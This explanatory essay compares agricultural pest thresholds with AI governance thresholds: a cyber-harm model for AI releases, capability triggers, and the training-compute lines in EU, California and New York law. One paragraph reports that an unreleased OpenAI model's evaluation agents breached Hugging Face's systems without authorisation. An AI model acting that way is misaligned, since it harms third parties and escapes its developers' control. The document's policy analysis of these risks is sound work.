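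Even the success rate taken from the test is doubtful. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, but they also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the added harm comes from crimes that the test does not cover.

A larger problem is that the test result affects only two of the ten rows in the calculation. The added harm is $49.9 billion for an AI model that never completes the test attack, compared with $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's level and $67.9 billion at Mythos Preview's. Entomologists can look for the aphid density at which the loss becomes worth preventing because a soybean plant without aphids loses nothing to them. Here the added harm is about fifty times the $1 billion limit even at a score of zero,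 so the calculation can't produce a threshold on the test's scale. Weaker models may well help with ordinary fraud, but a threshold for that would need a test of the abilities that fraud depends on.

The $67.9 billion total could be too low or too high. It covers only additional attempts, while the general formula also includes any increase in the success of attacks that criminals already make, as in the invented example. If existing attempts also succeeded at the higher rates the paper assumes for AI-assisted ones, the added harm would be about $164 billion. But the model also leaves out defensive uses of AI, such as finding and fixing flaws before criminals exploit them. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defenders cancelled all the added harm from the less skilled criminals, $18 billion would remain.

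All of these figures exceed $1 billion, so the finding about public access is more reliable than the specific estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues tested the finding with different baselines and strengths of AI defence, but they didn't vary their assumptions about how many attempts AI would add. At the central baseline, those assumptions would have to be 68 times too high for the harm to fall below the limit. For the largest category of fraud, that would mean AI adds about 0.3% more attempts instead of 20%. Such a small increase seems unlikely for a model anyone can use, though nobody has measured it.

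### The cost and effectiveness of safeguards

The exposure factor corresponds to K in the pest formula, the share of injury that a treatment prevents. But the exposure factor measures the share of harm that remains, so K is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining harm to the harm with unrestricted public access. Under the paper's central figures, safety filters prevent 42% of the added harm, and limiting access to vetted customers prevents 99.5%. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% to keep the added harm under $1 billion.

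The exposure factors are also estimates by Anterola and colleagues. In principle, a developer could calculate each factor from who gets access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often monitoring misses them, with an allowance for leaks. That would require independent audits of identity checks, monitoring and the security of the weights. The researchers therefore offer the 98.5% as a target for auditors and do not claim any company has reached it.

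Developers publish some relevant results. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are not values of K, because an attacker can try again after a refusal and OpenAI has filters and monitoring in addition to the model's refusals. A spray trial comes closer to measuring K because it counts the insects left in the field.

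The model has no counterpart to C, the cost of treatment. If its central figures were right, adding filters to a public model would prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year, and society would break even if the filters cost that much in computing, delay and lost legitimate use. Without an estimate of these costs, Anterola and colleagues cannot calculate an injury level, so they compare the harm with a fixed limit of $1 billion, which comes from legislation and is not based on the cost of safeguards.

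### Release conditions as local conditions

Crop prices, yields and spraying costs changed the aphid injury level about fivefold. Release conditions play a similar role for AI, but their effect in this harm model is much larger. The same AI system adds more than 400 times as much harm when its weights are published as when only vetted customers have access. A capability threshold therefore needs to specify the kind of release it applies to, because an ability that is tolerable in one may be intolerable in another. OpenAI made a similar distinction with Astra, which it planned to release generally while at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

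A developer can choose how to release its model, unlike a grower, who cannot set the price of soybeans. Restricting access is therefore a safeguard in its own right, but a theft can undo it. In the table, internal use causes almost no harm. If thieves took the weights and published them, the same model would add $135.8 billion in harm a year. On these figures, a yearly chance of such a theft above about 0.7% would by itself push the expected harm past $1 billion.

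The calculation also covers only people who misuse a model, so its near-zero figure for internal use leaves out harm from a model's own unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised a third party's systems, and it now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate route to severe harm, including during development.

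### The proposed trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete the whole 32-step attack on the simulated network. No model had done so before 2026. They prefer this simple test to a minimum success rate, such as 5%, because they would have to defend the number. Further triggers would apply to models that find flaws on their own and to models that break into well-defended systems unaided.

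The test must also set how much computing a model may use, because performance kept improving as the researchers allowed more. The proposal sets a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Without a fixed budget, a developer could keep its model below the threshold by allowing it too few tokens.

The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the outcome. This adds no protection, because a single success always puts the lower end of the specified Clopper–Pearson interval above zero. A short test is also likely to miss a model that can complete the attack only occasionally. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time.

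GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had already passed the first trigger in April, three months before the paper appeared, so the trigger can't give advance warning about frontier models. It would still hold every developer to the same minimum. However, no one can enforce it, because Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a standard shared across companies.

### Whether risk estimates should decide

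*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an earlier argument for starting from harm. It proposed that society first decide how much risk it will accept. Developers would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. United States aviation sets such a limit, of one in a billion per flight-hour, on the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing.

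This approach ties the threshold to the harm people care about and how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and gave less attention to how likely one was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance where attackers have no access to the model or defences have improved. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Measuring risks in the same units lets a company compare them, so it can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting another of equal size.

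The last advantage is not yet available in practice. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a number. For automated AI research, they used the speed of progress instead of harm.

Koessler and colleagues themselves regarded AI risk estimates as too unreliable to settle a decision, and they warned that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the cyber model, a small change in assumptions could be enough to bring an estimate under the limit. Access for vetted customers falls below the $1 billion limit at the central baseline, but it would exceed the limit if the exposure factors were a little over three times higher. No one has measured those factors, and a developer that wanted to release a model could defend a wide range of values.

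Setting the limit also requires a decision about how much to spend on reducing risk, which better data would not settle. Several industries require operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. That rule demands more than the grower's, which requires action only up to the break-even point. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to make such decisions.

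They recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. It says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm and incorporates risk estimates into its tiers, but the tier descriptions contain no figures for outsiders to check.

Entomologists also used a calculation to inform their threshold, but not to set it. Their trials, however, could have shown that 250 aphids per plant was badly wrong, and the cyber model cannot yet show that about a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing their estimates with crime surveys, insurance claims and safeguard audits, and expect the incident reports required by Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act to help.

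## Pollen beetle in oilseed rape: adapting a threshold to the field and replacing an old one

In the cyberattack model, the harm from an AI system depended on how its developer released it. The harm from pollen beetles, a pest of oilseed rape, similarly depends on local conditions. For years, British farm advisers used a main threshold of 15 beetles per plant, with lower thresholds for crops they thought vulnerable. In 2013 they replaced these with a scale from 7 to 25 beetles per plant, depending on the number of plants per square metre.

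Pollen beetles are about 2.5 mm long and fly into the crop in spring, on dry days above 15°C. They bite into unopened buds to reach the pollen, and many of the damaged buds die. Once the flowers open, the beetles feed on them instead and the crop is no longer at risk. Growers therefore need the threshold only during the bud stage, which lasts up to six weeks.

### A threshold of unknown origin

Farmers Weekly's *New pollen beetle threshold challenges old wisdom* lists the thresholds at which advisers used to recommend spraying: 15 beetles per plant for an ordinary winter crop, 5 for a backward (poorly grown) crop, 3 for a spring-sown crop and 2 for a hybrid variety. Hybrids had the lowest threshold because farmers sow them thinly, and advisers assumed that a thin crop would suffer more. HGCA, which funds cereal and oilseed research through an industry levy, then reviewed all its thresholds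 for arable pests. Nobody could find the data or the science behind the pollen beetle figures.

Many growers had not been following the old thresholds anyway. *Validation of an integrated pest management (IPM) strategy for pollen beetle* (Ellis, Berry and colleagues, 2017) cites surveys from 2002, 2004 and 2006. In those years, growers aimed between 20% and 36% of the insecticides they applied to oilseed rape at pollen beetles, although the average count never exceeded 6 per plant. The sprays were cheap and counting beetles took time. Steve Ellis, an entomologist at the agricultural consultancy ADAS, also blamed a lack of confidence in the old advice. Meanwhile the beetles were evolving resistance to pyrethroids, the class of insecticides that later failed against soybean aphids. Scientists first detected resistant pollen beetles in Britain in 2006.

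HGCA, then a division of the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), paid ADAS to derive new thresholds. According to AHDB's *Re-evaluating thresholds for pollen beetle in oilseed rape*, the project ran from 2008 to 2011 and cost HGCA £112,386. Farming News' *Know your plant density to control pollen beetle* dates the thresholds' first publication to 2013, and AHDB still publishes them.

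### From spare flowers to beetles

Oilseed rape produces more flowers than it turns into pods, so it can lose some buds without losing yield. Ellis and his colleague Pete Berry first measured this surplus, which they called excess flowers, by counting the flowers on a plant and subtracting the pods at harvest. They repeated the count for a range of varieties sown at 10 to 200 seeds per square metre.

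The results contradicted the old advice. Hybrids had about as many spare flowers as conventional varieties, and spring crops had about as many as winter crops. Plants in thin crops had more spare flowers each because they had room to branch.

Next, the researchers confined up to 50 beetles on potted plants and found that a single beetle could destroy nine buds. The threshold follows from the two measurements:

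threshold in beetles per plant = spare flowers per plant ÷ buds destroyed per beetle

A plant with 162 spare flowers, for instance, can feed 18 beetles before it loses any yield. Growers cannot use the formula themselves, because by the time they can count the flowers, the beetles no longer threaten the crop. The number of plants per square metre predicts the number of spare flowers reasonably well within a season and is available months earlier, so Ellis and Berry used it as a proxy.

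The table gives the published thresholds, which have not changed since 2013, and the number of spare flowers each implies. The last two columns show what the thresholds would be if each beetle destroyed 6 or 77 buds instead of 9.

| Plants per square metre | Published threshold, beetles per plant | Implied spare flowers per plant | Threshold at 6 buds per beetle | Threshold at 77 buds per beetle |
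|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 25 | 225 | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| 30–50 | 18 | 162 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 50–70 | 11 | 99 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| More than 70 | 7 | 63 | 10.5 | 0.8 |

Both alternatives come from experiments. When Ellis and Berry put ten beetles on a plant, each destroyed only six buds, probably because they were competing for food. The figure of 77 is an extrapolation from a 2015 study by Ferguson and colleagues, who placed single females on cut flower stems in heated cabinets. Some females damaged seven buds in 20 hours. At seven a day, a beetle would destroy 77 buds over the 11-day pot experiment.

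Ellis and colleagues give reasons to doubt a figure as high as 77. The cabinets were kept at 12 to 20°C, whereas the pots stood in an open-sided polytunnel where some nights were close to freezing and the beetles may not have fed. Ferguson's team had also chosen stems with buds of the size beetles prefer. These objections are fair, but they don't show that nine is correct. If the true figure were 18, every threshold on the scale would be half as high.

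Under the revised scale, a square metre of crop can feed roughly the same number of beetles whether it is thin or dense. At 40 plants per square metre, the threshold of 18 beetles per plant equals 720 beetles per square metre, and at 60 plants, 11 per plant equals 660. Much of the adjustment for plant density corrects for counting beetles per plant, since the same swarm puts more beetles on each plant when there are fewer plants. The old threshold of 15 per plant allowed twice as many beetles per square metre at 80 plants as at 40, and the revision lowered it to 7 for dense crops.

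Ellis and colleagues give the range of spare flowers as 531 to 14,087 per plant, but these figures are probably per square metre. Even 531 per plant would justify a threshold of 59 beetles per plant, and on a graph of spare flowers against plant numbers in slides by Ellis (2018), the flower axis stops at 400. If the range is per square metre, the poorest crop in the study could have fed only 59 beetles per square metre, about a tenth of what the threshold scale allows. The researchers did find large differences between seasons, which they could not predict.

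The scale marks the damage boundary, the point where the spare flowers run out and loss begins, so a grower who follows it will tend to spray too early rather than too late, provided the biological figures are right. Unlike the soybean aphid threshold, it doesn't include the crop price or the cost of spraying, so it doesn't go out of date when prices change.

### What the follow-up trials could test

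HGCA's successor division paid another £120,000 for trials that started in 2013. Ellis and colleagues compared sprayed and unsprayed plots, but the beetles never exceeded the threshold, so the researchers imitated beetle damage by cutting off buds. The most severe treatment removed every bud from the main flowering stem, an average of 74 per plant at the site where they counted, but did not significantly reduce yield.

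At nine buds per beetle, about eight beetles would destroy 74 buds. The researchers calculated thresholds of 23 for plots with 37 plants per square metre and 9 for plots with 73. The published thresholds are lower, at 18 and 7, apparently because each covers a range of plant densities and is set for the densest crops in that range. The team called the result a partial validation, showing that crops with fewer beetles than the threshold do not need spraying. No treatment removed enough buds to show whether yield falls when beetle numbers exceed the threshold. In the soybean aphid trials, by contrast, the unsprayed plots had enough aphids for researchers to measure the yield loss.

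The pruning experiment also could not test the figure of nine buds destroyed per beetle, because the researchers used that figure to convert buds into beetles. If a beetle destroyed 77 buds, the most severe treatment would have simulated only one beetle per plant. The experiment does support the claim that a plant can lose dozens of buds with little or no reduction in yield.

Growers had worried that earlier damage might use up this tolerance. The team mowed some plots to imitate grazing by pigeons. Mowing cut yield by an average of 0.23 tonnes per hectare, which was not statistically significant, and mown plots tolerated bud loss as well as unmown plots did. Pruning also did not reduce yield in a crop with 6.6 larvae per plant of another pest, the cabbage stem flea beetle. Some farms in eastern England have had several times as many larvae, and nobody has tested the threshold there.

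### What a local threshold costs the grower

The new threshold requires growers to count plants as well as beetles, whereas the old one required only a beetle count. AHDB's *The management of pollen beetle in oilseed rape* tells growers to count plants at several places in the field, and to count again in spring if many die over winter. They then count beetles on at least ten plants along a line of 30 metres or more from the edge of the field towards the middle.

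Will Foss, an agronomist in Suffolk, objected in Farmers Weekly that this takes longer and leaves growers with more numbers to remember. He also pointed out that few crops are even, and a field may be thick at one end and thin at the other, where pigeons have been feeding. The trials supported this point, as a single plant count in one field in 2014 could have led to a threshold of 7 or 18, depending on where the grower stood. Beetles also gather in patches. Ellis and colleagues themselves questioned whether one threshold for a whole field is valid, and whether growers can measure plant density well enough in practice.

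Near the edge of a plant-density band, a slightly wrong plant count can reverse the decision to spray, even if the beetle count is correct. With 15 beetles per plant, a grower should spray if they count 51 plants per square metre but not if they count 49.

Setting the threshold for each field can also save work. Average counts rarely exceed 15 beetles per plant, so Ellis and colleagues suggest that growers spend their time on other fields when the plant count puts the threshold above 15, or even above 10. Farmers can count plants well before the beetles arrive, so in a thin, even crop, one count early in the year may replace weeks of looking for beetles.

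Baited sticky traps could not replace counting beetles on plants because the catch varied too much from year to year. An estimate of beetles per plant from the trap would have been right only 38% of the time. An online forecast of beetle migration did better. Growers using it needed about a third fewer field visits than with weekly checks, and with either method they sprayed about a third less than if they had sprayed as a precaution. The sprays did not significantly increase yield.

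Spraying against pollen beetle has fallen since the revision. Growers treated 54% of the oilseed rape area for the pest in 2012, 40% in 2014, 22% in 2016 and 15% in 2018, according to official survey data in NIAB's *Thresholds to behold*. The article presents this as evidence that farmers are adopting thresholds, but something else, such as resistance or a general move away from insecticides, probably explains much of the decline. Spraying against pod midge and seed weevil, two other pests of the crop, fell from 44% to 15% over the same years, although the new scale does not apply to them.

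### Thresholds that change during the season

The pollen beetle threshold based on plant density stays the same until flowering, when spraying is no longer needed. A dynamic threshold changes during the season in response to crop growth, weather and natural enemies. Many European countries already vary their pollen beetle thresholds with the crop's growth stage.

The British figure of nine buds per beetle in 11 days is about 0.8 buds a day. If beetles feed steadily at that rate, a plant with 162 spare flowers can tolerate 18 beetles for 11 days. It can tolerate about 36 if flowering is only five or six days away, but only about 5 if the beetles arrive at the start of a six-week bud stage and all stay. The same count matters much more early in a long, cool spring than just before the flowers open.

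Temperature also affects how fast the beetles feed. In Ferguson's experiment, beetles damaged more buds in the warmer cabinets, so a threshold from a cool polytunnel may be too high for a warm April. Fixed thresholds generally share this weakness. Growing Produce's *When Economic Thresholds for Insect Management Don't Match the Weather* warns American vegetable growers that heat speeds up insect development and can shift the timing that published thresholds depend on.

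The decision to spray also depends on whether more beetles are likely to arrive. Growers in mainland Europe use a forecasting system called proPlant, which estimates this from local weather. If a field is just below the threshold and migration has finished, the grower can leave it alone. If migration has only begun, the grower has reason to check the field again soon. A simplified version tried by British growers predicted the start of migration to within a week 65% of the time, and most of its wrong predictions were too early.

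Natural enemies would change some thresholds more than others. Predators slow soybean aphids within days, which justifies a higher threshold. The wasps that attack pollen beetles arrive during flowering and kill larvae, too late to save most of that year's buds. They mainly reduce the number of beetles the next year, so counting wasps would help little in deciding whether to spray now.

Researchers have gone furthest in this direction with the wheat bulb fly, whose larvae kill wheat shoots. A 2022 system calculates a threshold from two models, one predicting how many flies to expect and the other how many shoots the crop will have. The threshold adapts to each crop, but a grower must trust two forecasts instead of one published number.

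### Why old thresholds stay in use

The missing pollen beetle data were not unusual. Citing a 2017 review by Ramsden, Kendall, Ellis and Berry, Leather and Atanasova (2017) state in *Without up to date pest thresholds sustainable agriculture is nothing but a pipe-dream* that almost all thresholds for invertebrate pests of British arable crops depend on data from many decades ago or have no apparent peer-reviewed basis. They found much the same in Bulgaria. In Canada, Alberta's official guidance states that many of its thresholds have no research behind them.

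Since then, researchers have re-examined some of the British thresholds for wheat, mostly by calculation. In *Thresholds and prediction models to support the sustainable management of herbivorous insects*, Leybourne, Storer and colleagues (2024) used pollen beetle as their model and calculated that wheat can tolerate more gout fly, another pest that destroys shoots, than the accepted threshold allows. The 2022 work on wheat bulb fly reached a similar conclusion. Both old thresholds were still the accepted ones in 2024. Researchers have proposed a threshold for saddle gall midge but never tested it. Yellow wheat blossom midge has none, and most growers use the threshold for a related species.

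A threshold's age alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. The British threshold for grain aphids dates from 1979, when cereal varieties were about 50% taller. Modern plants divide their resources differently between stem and grain, and Leather and Atanasova could not say whether the right threshold is now higher or lower. A stale threshold, one still used after conditions have changed, can lead a grower to spray needlessly or to accept a loss unknowingly, and either mistake is hard to see from a single harvest.

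Money is the main obstacle to replacing these thresholds. Leather and Atanasova count six major crops in Britain with at least six important insect pests each, or 36 thresholds, and they say research councils and other funders appear unwilling to pay for the work. If each threshold cost as much as the original pollen beetle project, all 36 would cost about £4 million, or more than £8 million with follow-up trials that cost as much as those for pollen beetle. New crop varieties could then make the results obsolete. No single grower gains enough to pay for this, and a company that sells insecticide has little reason to. A levy board can pay because it spreads the cost across the industry, but it must choose which pests come first.

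The EU directive on the sustainable use of pesticides, 2009/128/EC, sets out eight principles of integrated pest management, which *Integrated pest management strategies for cabbage stem flea beetle* (Ortega-Ramos, 2021) applies to that pest. Annex III calls for scientifically sound thresholds, but the directive contains no pest counts. Before treating, growers must, where feasible, take into account the thresholds for their region, crop and climate. If the only available number is decades old, they can comply by consulting it. Because the directive doesn't set the numbers, HGCA could replace its pollen beetle threshold without waiting for anyone to amend the law. Legislators lose this advantage when they write a figure for training compute into an AI statute.

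## Training-compute thresholds in law: how a fixed number goes out of date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to determine which models or developers have extra safety duties. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, much as British growers count plants to estimate how many flowers a crop can spare. But developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a fixed threshold comes to correspond to more capable models.

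### Why legislators count operations

Engineers estimate the main training run of a large language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, or model weight, to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

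A developer picks both quantities before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. A test for a dangerous ability can only be run once the model exists, and its result depends on how well the testers elicit that ability. An auditor can also check the compute count against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Since runs of this size cost millions of dollars, the threshold excludes most universities and small firms without anyone having to examine their models.

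Later stages of training complicate the count. California's definition, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, and other fine-tuning. It does not mention the computing used to generate artificial training text. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes that as well, so the same model can have a different total under each law. Neither law counts the computing a model uses once it is in service, although more computing at that stage also improves results, as it did in the simulated network attack.

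### What each number triggers

| Rule | Line, in operations | What crossing it changes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model becomes a "frontier model" and its maker a "frontier developer" | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
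| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident; in force from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | The company came under a reporting duty, even while only planning the model | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests |

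The European threshold applies to the model, and exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still supply some documentation and have a copyright policy.

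In California, the compute threshold determines which models are frontier models, and a company that has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

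New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws. President Biden had issued the earlier federal order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025. The same threshold, 10²⁶, stayed in use for a few more months in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which used it to decide which models to control, until the Trump administration dropped that rule too.

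None of these figures has a published derivation like that of the aphid threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* mentions that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended 10²⁶. A threshold set by expert judgement may still be sensible, but without a published calculation, nobody can update it by putting in new measurements.

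### The arithmetic of drift

To update such a line, a regulator would need to know how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale that combines results from many tests, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same one. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need about a sixth as many operations each year to reach the same level. The Reason Foundation uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months. With an improvement of g times a year:

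operations needed after t years = original operations ÷ gᵗ

The table applies both rates to a level of ability that first took 10²⁶ operations.

| Time since the first such model | Sixfold a year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, a model with that ability would fall outside California's definition almost at once and outside the European presumption after about 15 months. At the slower rate, it would stay within the European presumption for nearly four and a half years. Similarly, if pollen beetles each ate six times as much every spring as they had the spring before, the formula's threshold of 18 beetles per plant would have to fall to 3 after one year.

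The gap between the two rates matters as much as the drift itself. From October 2023, when Biden signed the order, to December 2026, efficiency would have improved about 250-fold at one rate and fivefold at the other. To represent the same ability as in 2023, the 10²⁶ threshold would now have to be 4 × 10²³ at the faster rate or 2 × 10²⁵ at the slower one, which would make for very different laws. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the efficient methods. A company that keeps its methods secret may reach a given ability with far less computing than its competitors.

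Meanwhile, developers with more chips can train larger models, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concluded that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or raise the threshold.

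Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, while growth in training compute is a reason to raise it. Which matters more depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon, the threshold must fall as that ability needs less compute, because it remains just as dangerous. If they want to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should follow those models, even if last year's are no longer covered. California's law leans towards the second purpose, since it directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

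### Claude models below the line

By that standard, California's number already appears to be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company trains its Claude models. Its main disclosure, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), was that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in ability.

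*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. California's legal total also includes it, so the two are comparable in at least that respect. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations.

If one of them took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would still be well above the European threshold, and the full set of duties for systemic risk would apply. If it took 9 × 10²⁴, the presumption would not apply, and the model would have those duties only if its capabilities or a Commission decision placed it in the systemic-risk category.

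Neither model is a frontier model under California's SB 53. The law's main duties concern frontier models, so the developer would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing either model, cover it in its safety framework, or report an incident that involved only that model. The same will be true in New York once its law takes effect. Negligence and fraud law would still apply, as would any commitments in the company's own policy, since capability thresholds do not depend on the operation count.

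The company might still count as a frontier developer because of another model. One commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic must still give California a framework and reports for those models. A developer that kept every model below that threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable its models were.

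### Who may change the number

The European Commission has the most direct power to change a threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. At sixfold a year, efficiency improves about 2.4 times in six months, so a threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it would be off by that factor at the end of the longest objection period.

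Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. An amendment removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to adopt them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

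That timetable is slow compared with the gains in efficiency. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. If the legislature passed the department's recommendation as an ordinary bill in 2027, the new number would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. In those 19 months, efficiency would improve about 17-fold at the faster rate and a little more than twofold at the slower one. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but needs a two-thirds majority.

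The criteria for the review also favour keeping some kind of compute count. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, where a capability test does badly. But Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify compute, because their estimates had been wrong until a company announcement corrected them. An audit could verify the count, but only if someone has the right to inspect the records.

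In New York the number is in the statute, so changing it takes another act of the legislature. The executive branch could revise or abolish the number in the federal order more quickly. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and used 10²⁶ only until the Secretary did so. No replacement had appeared by the time a new president withdrew the order.

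### Revisions proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The proposal would apply federal duties to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and that a capability-based threshold might then make sense.

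EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the cutoff as too low. He said it is about 100 times below what leading models use, roughly 10²⁷, and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's figures, released four days after Sacks spoke, show that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of 10²⁷. The worry about small firms is reasonable, but Anthropic's version addresses much of it with its revenue and spending tests. However, those tests would also exempt a small company with an efficient and dangerous model.

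In Congress, the first draft that year was the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would have covered only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it might also have overridden the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft in July. By December there were three main federal proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared:

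| Proposal | Who would decide | What they would decide |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Department, including its AI testing centre, CAISI | Safety standards, whether to block a release, and whether companies must limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verifiers | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
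| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verifiers | How to evaluate models and whether to block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards |

All three would leave the decisive judgements to a regulator instead of fixing them in the statute. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because "inputs" could include computing power and CAISI could require a company to specify a limit and keep to it. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None would override stronger state laws. A federal definition could still affect California's, because the Department of Technology must align its advice with federal law where that fits the purposes of SB 53.

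California is also considering more flexible limits. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for state safety standards that all AI companies must follow, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A bill followed in December. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to such work, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Between adjustments, efficiency would improve by a factor of only about 1.6, even at the faster rate.

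### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents the compute count as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Supporters of these thresholds do not claim that the count measures danger. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. In farming terms, an adviser would use the count to choose which fields to scout, then use what the scouting found to decide whether to spray. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

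A threshold used as a first filter should be low, because notifying a regulator about a harmless model takes little effort, while a dangerous model that nobody examines could do great harm. The European law suits this use fairly well because the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. SB 53 suits it less well because it has no way to cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

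A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may still catch the most capable models. The LessWrong commenter who guessed that Mythos and Fable exceeded it also estimated that matching an early version of Fable would take about 10²⁶ operations, even with 2026's improvements. If the worst dangers begin at that model's level of capability, the threshold has not yet failed, but the next improvement in efficiency would let a developer train such a model with less compute than the threshold.

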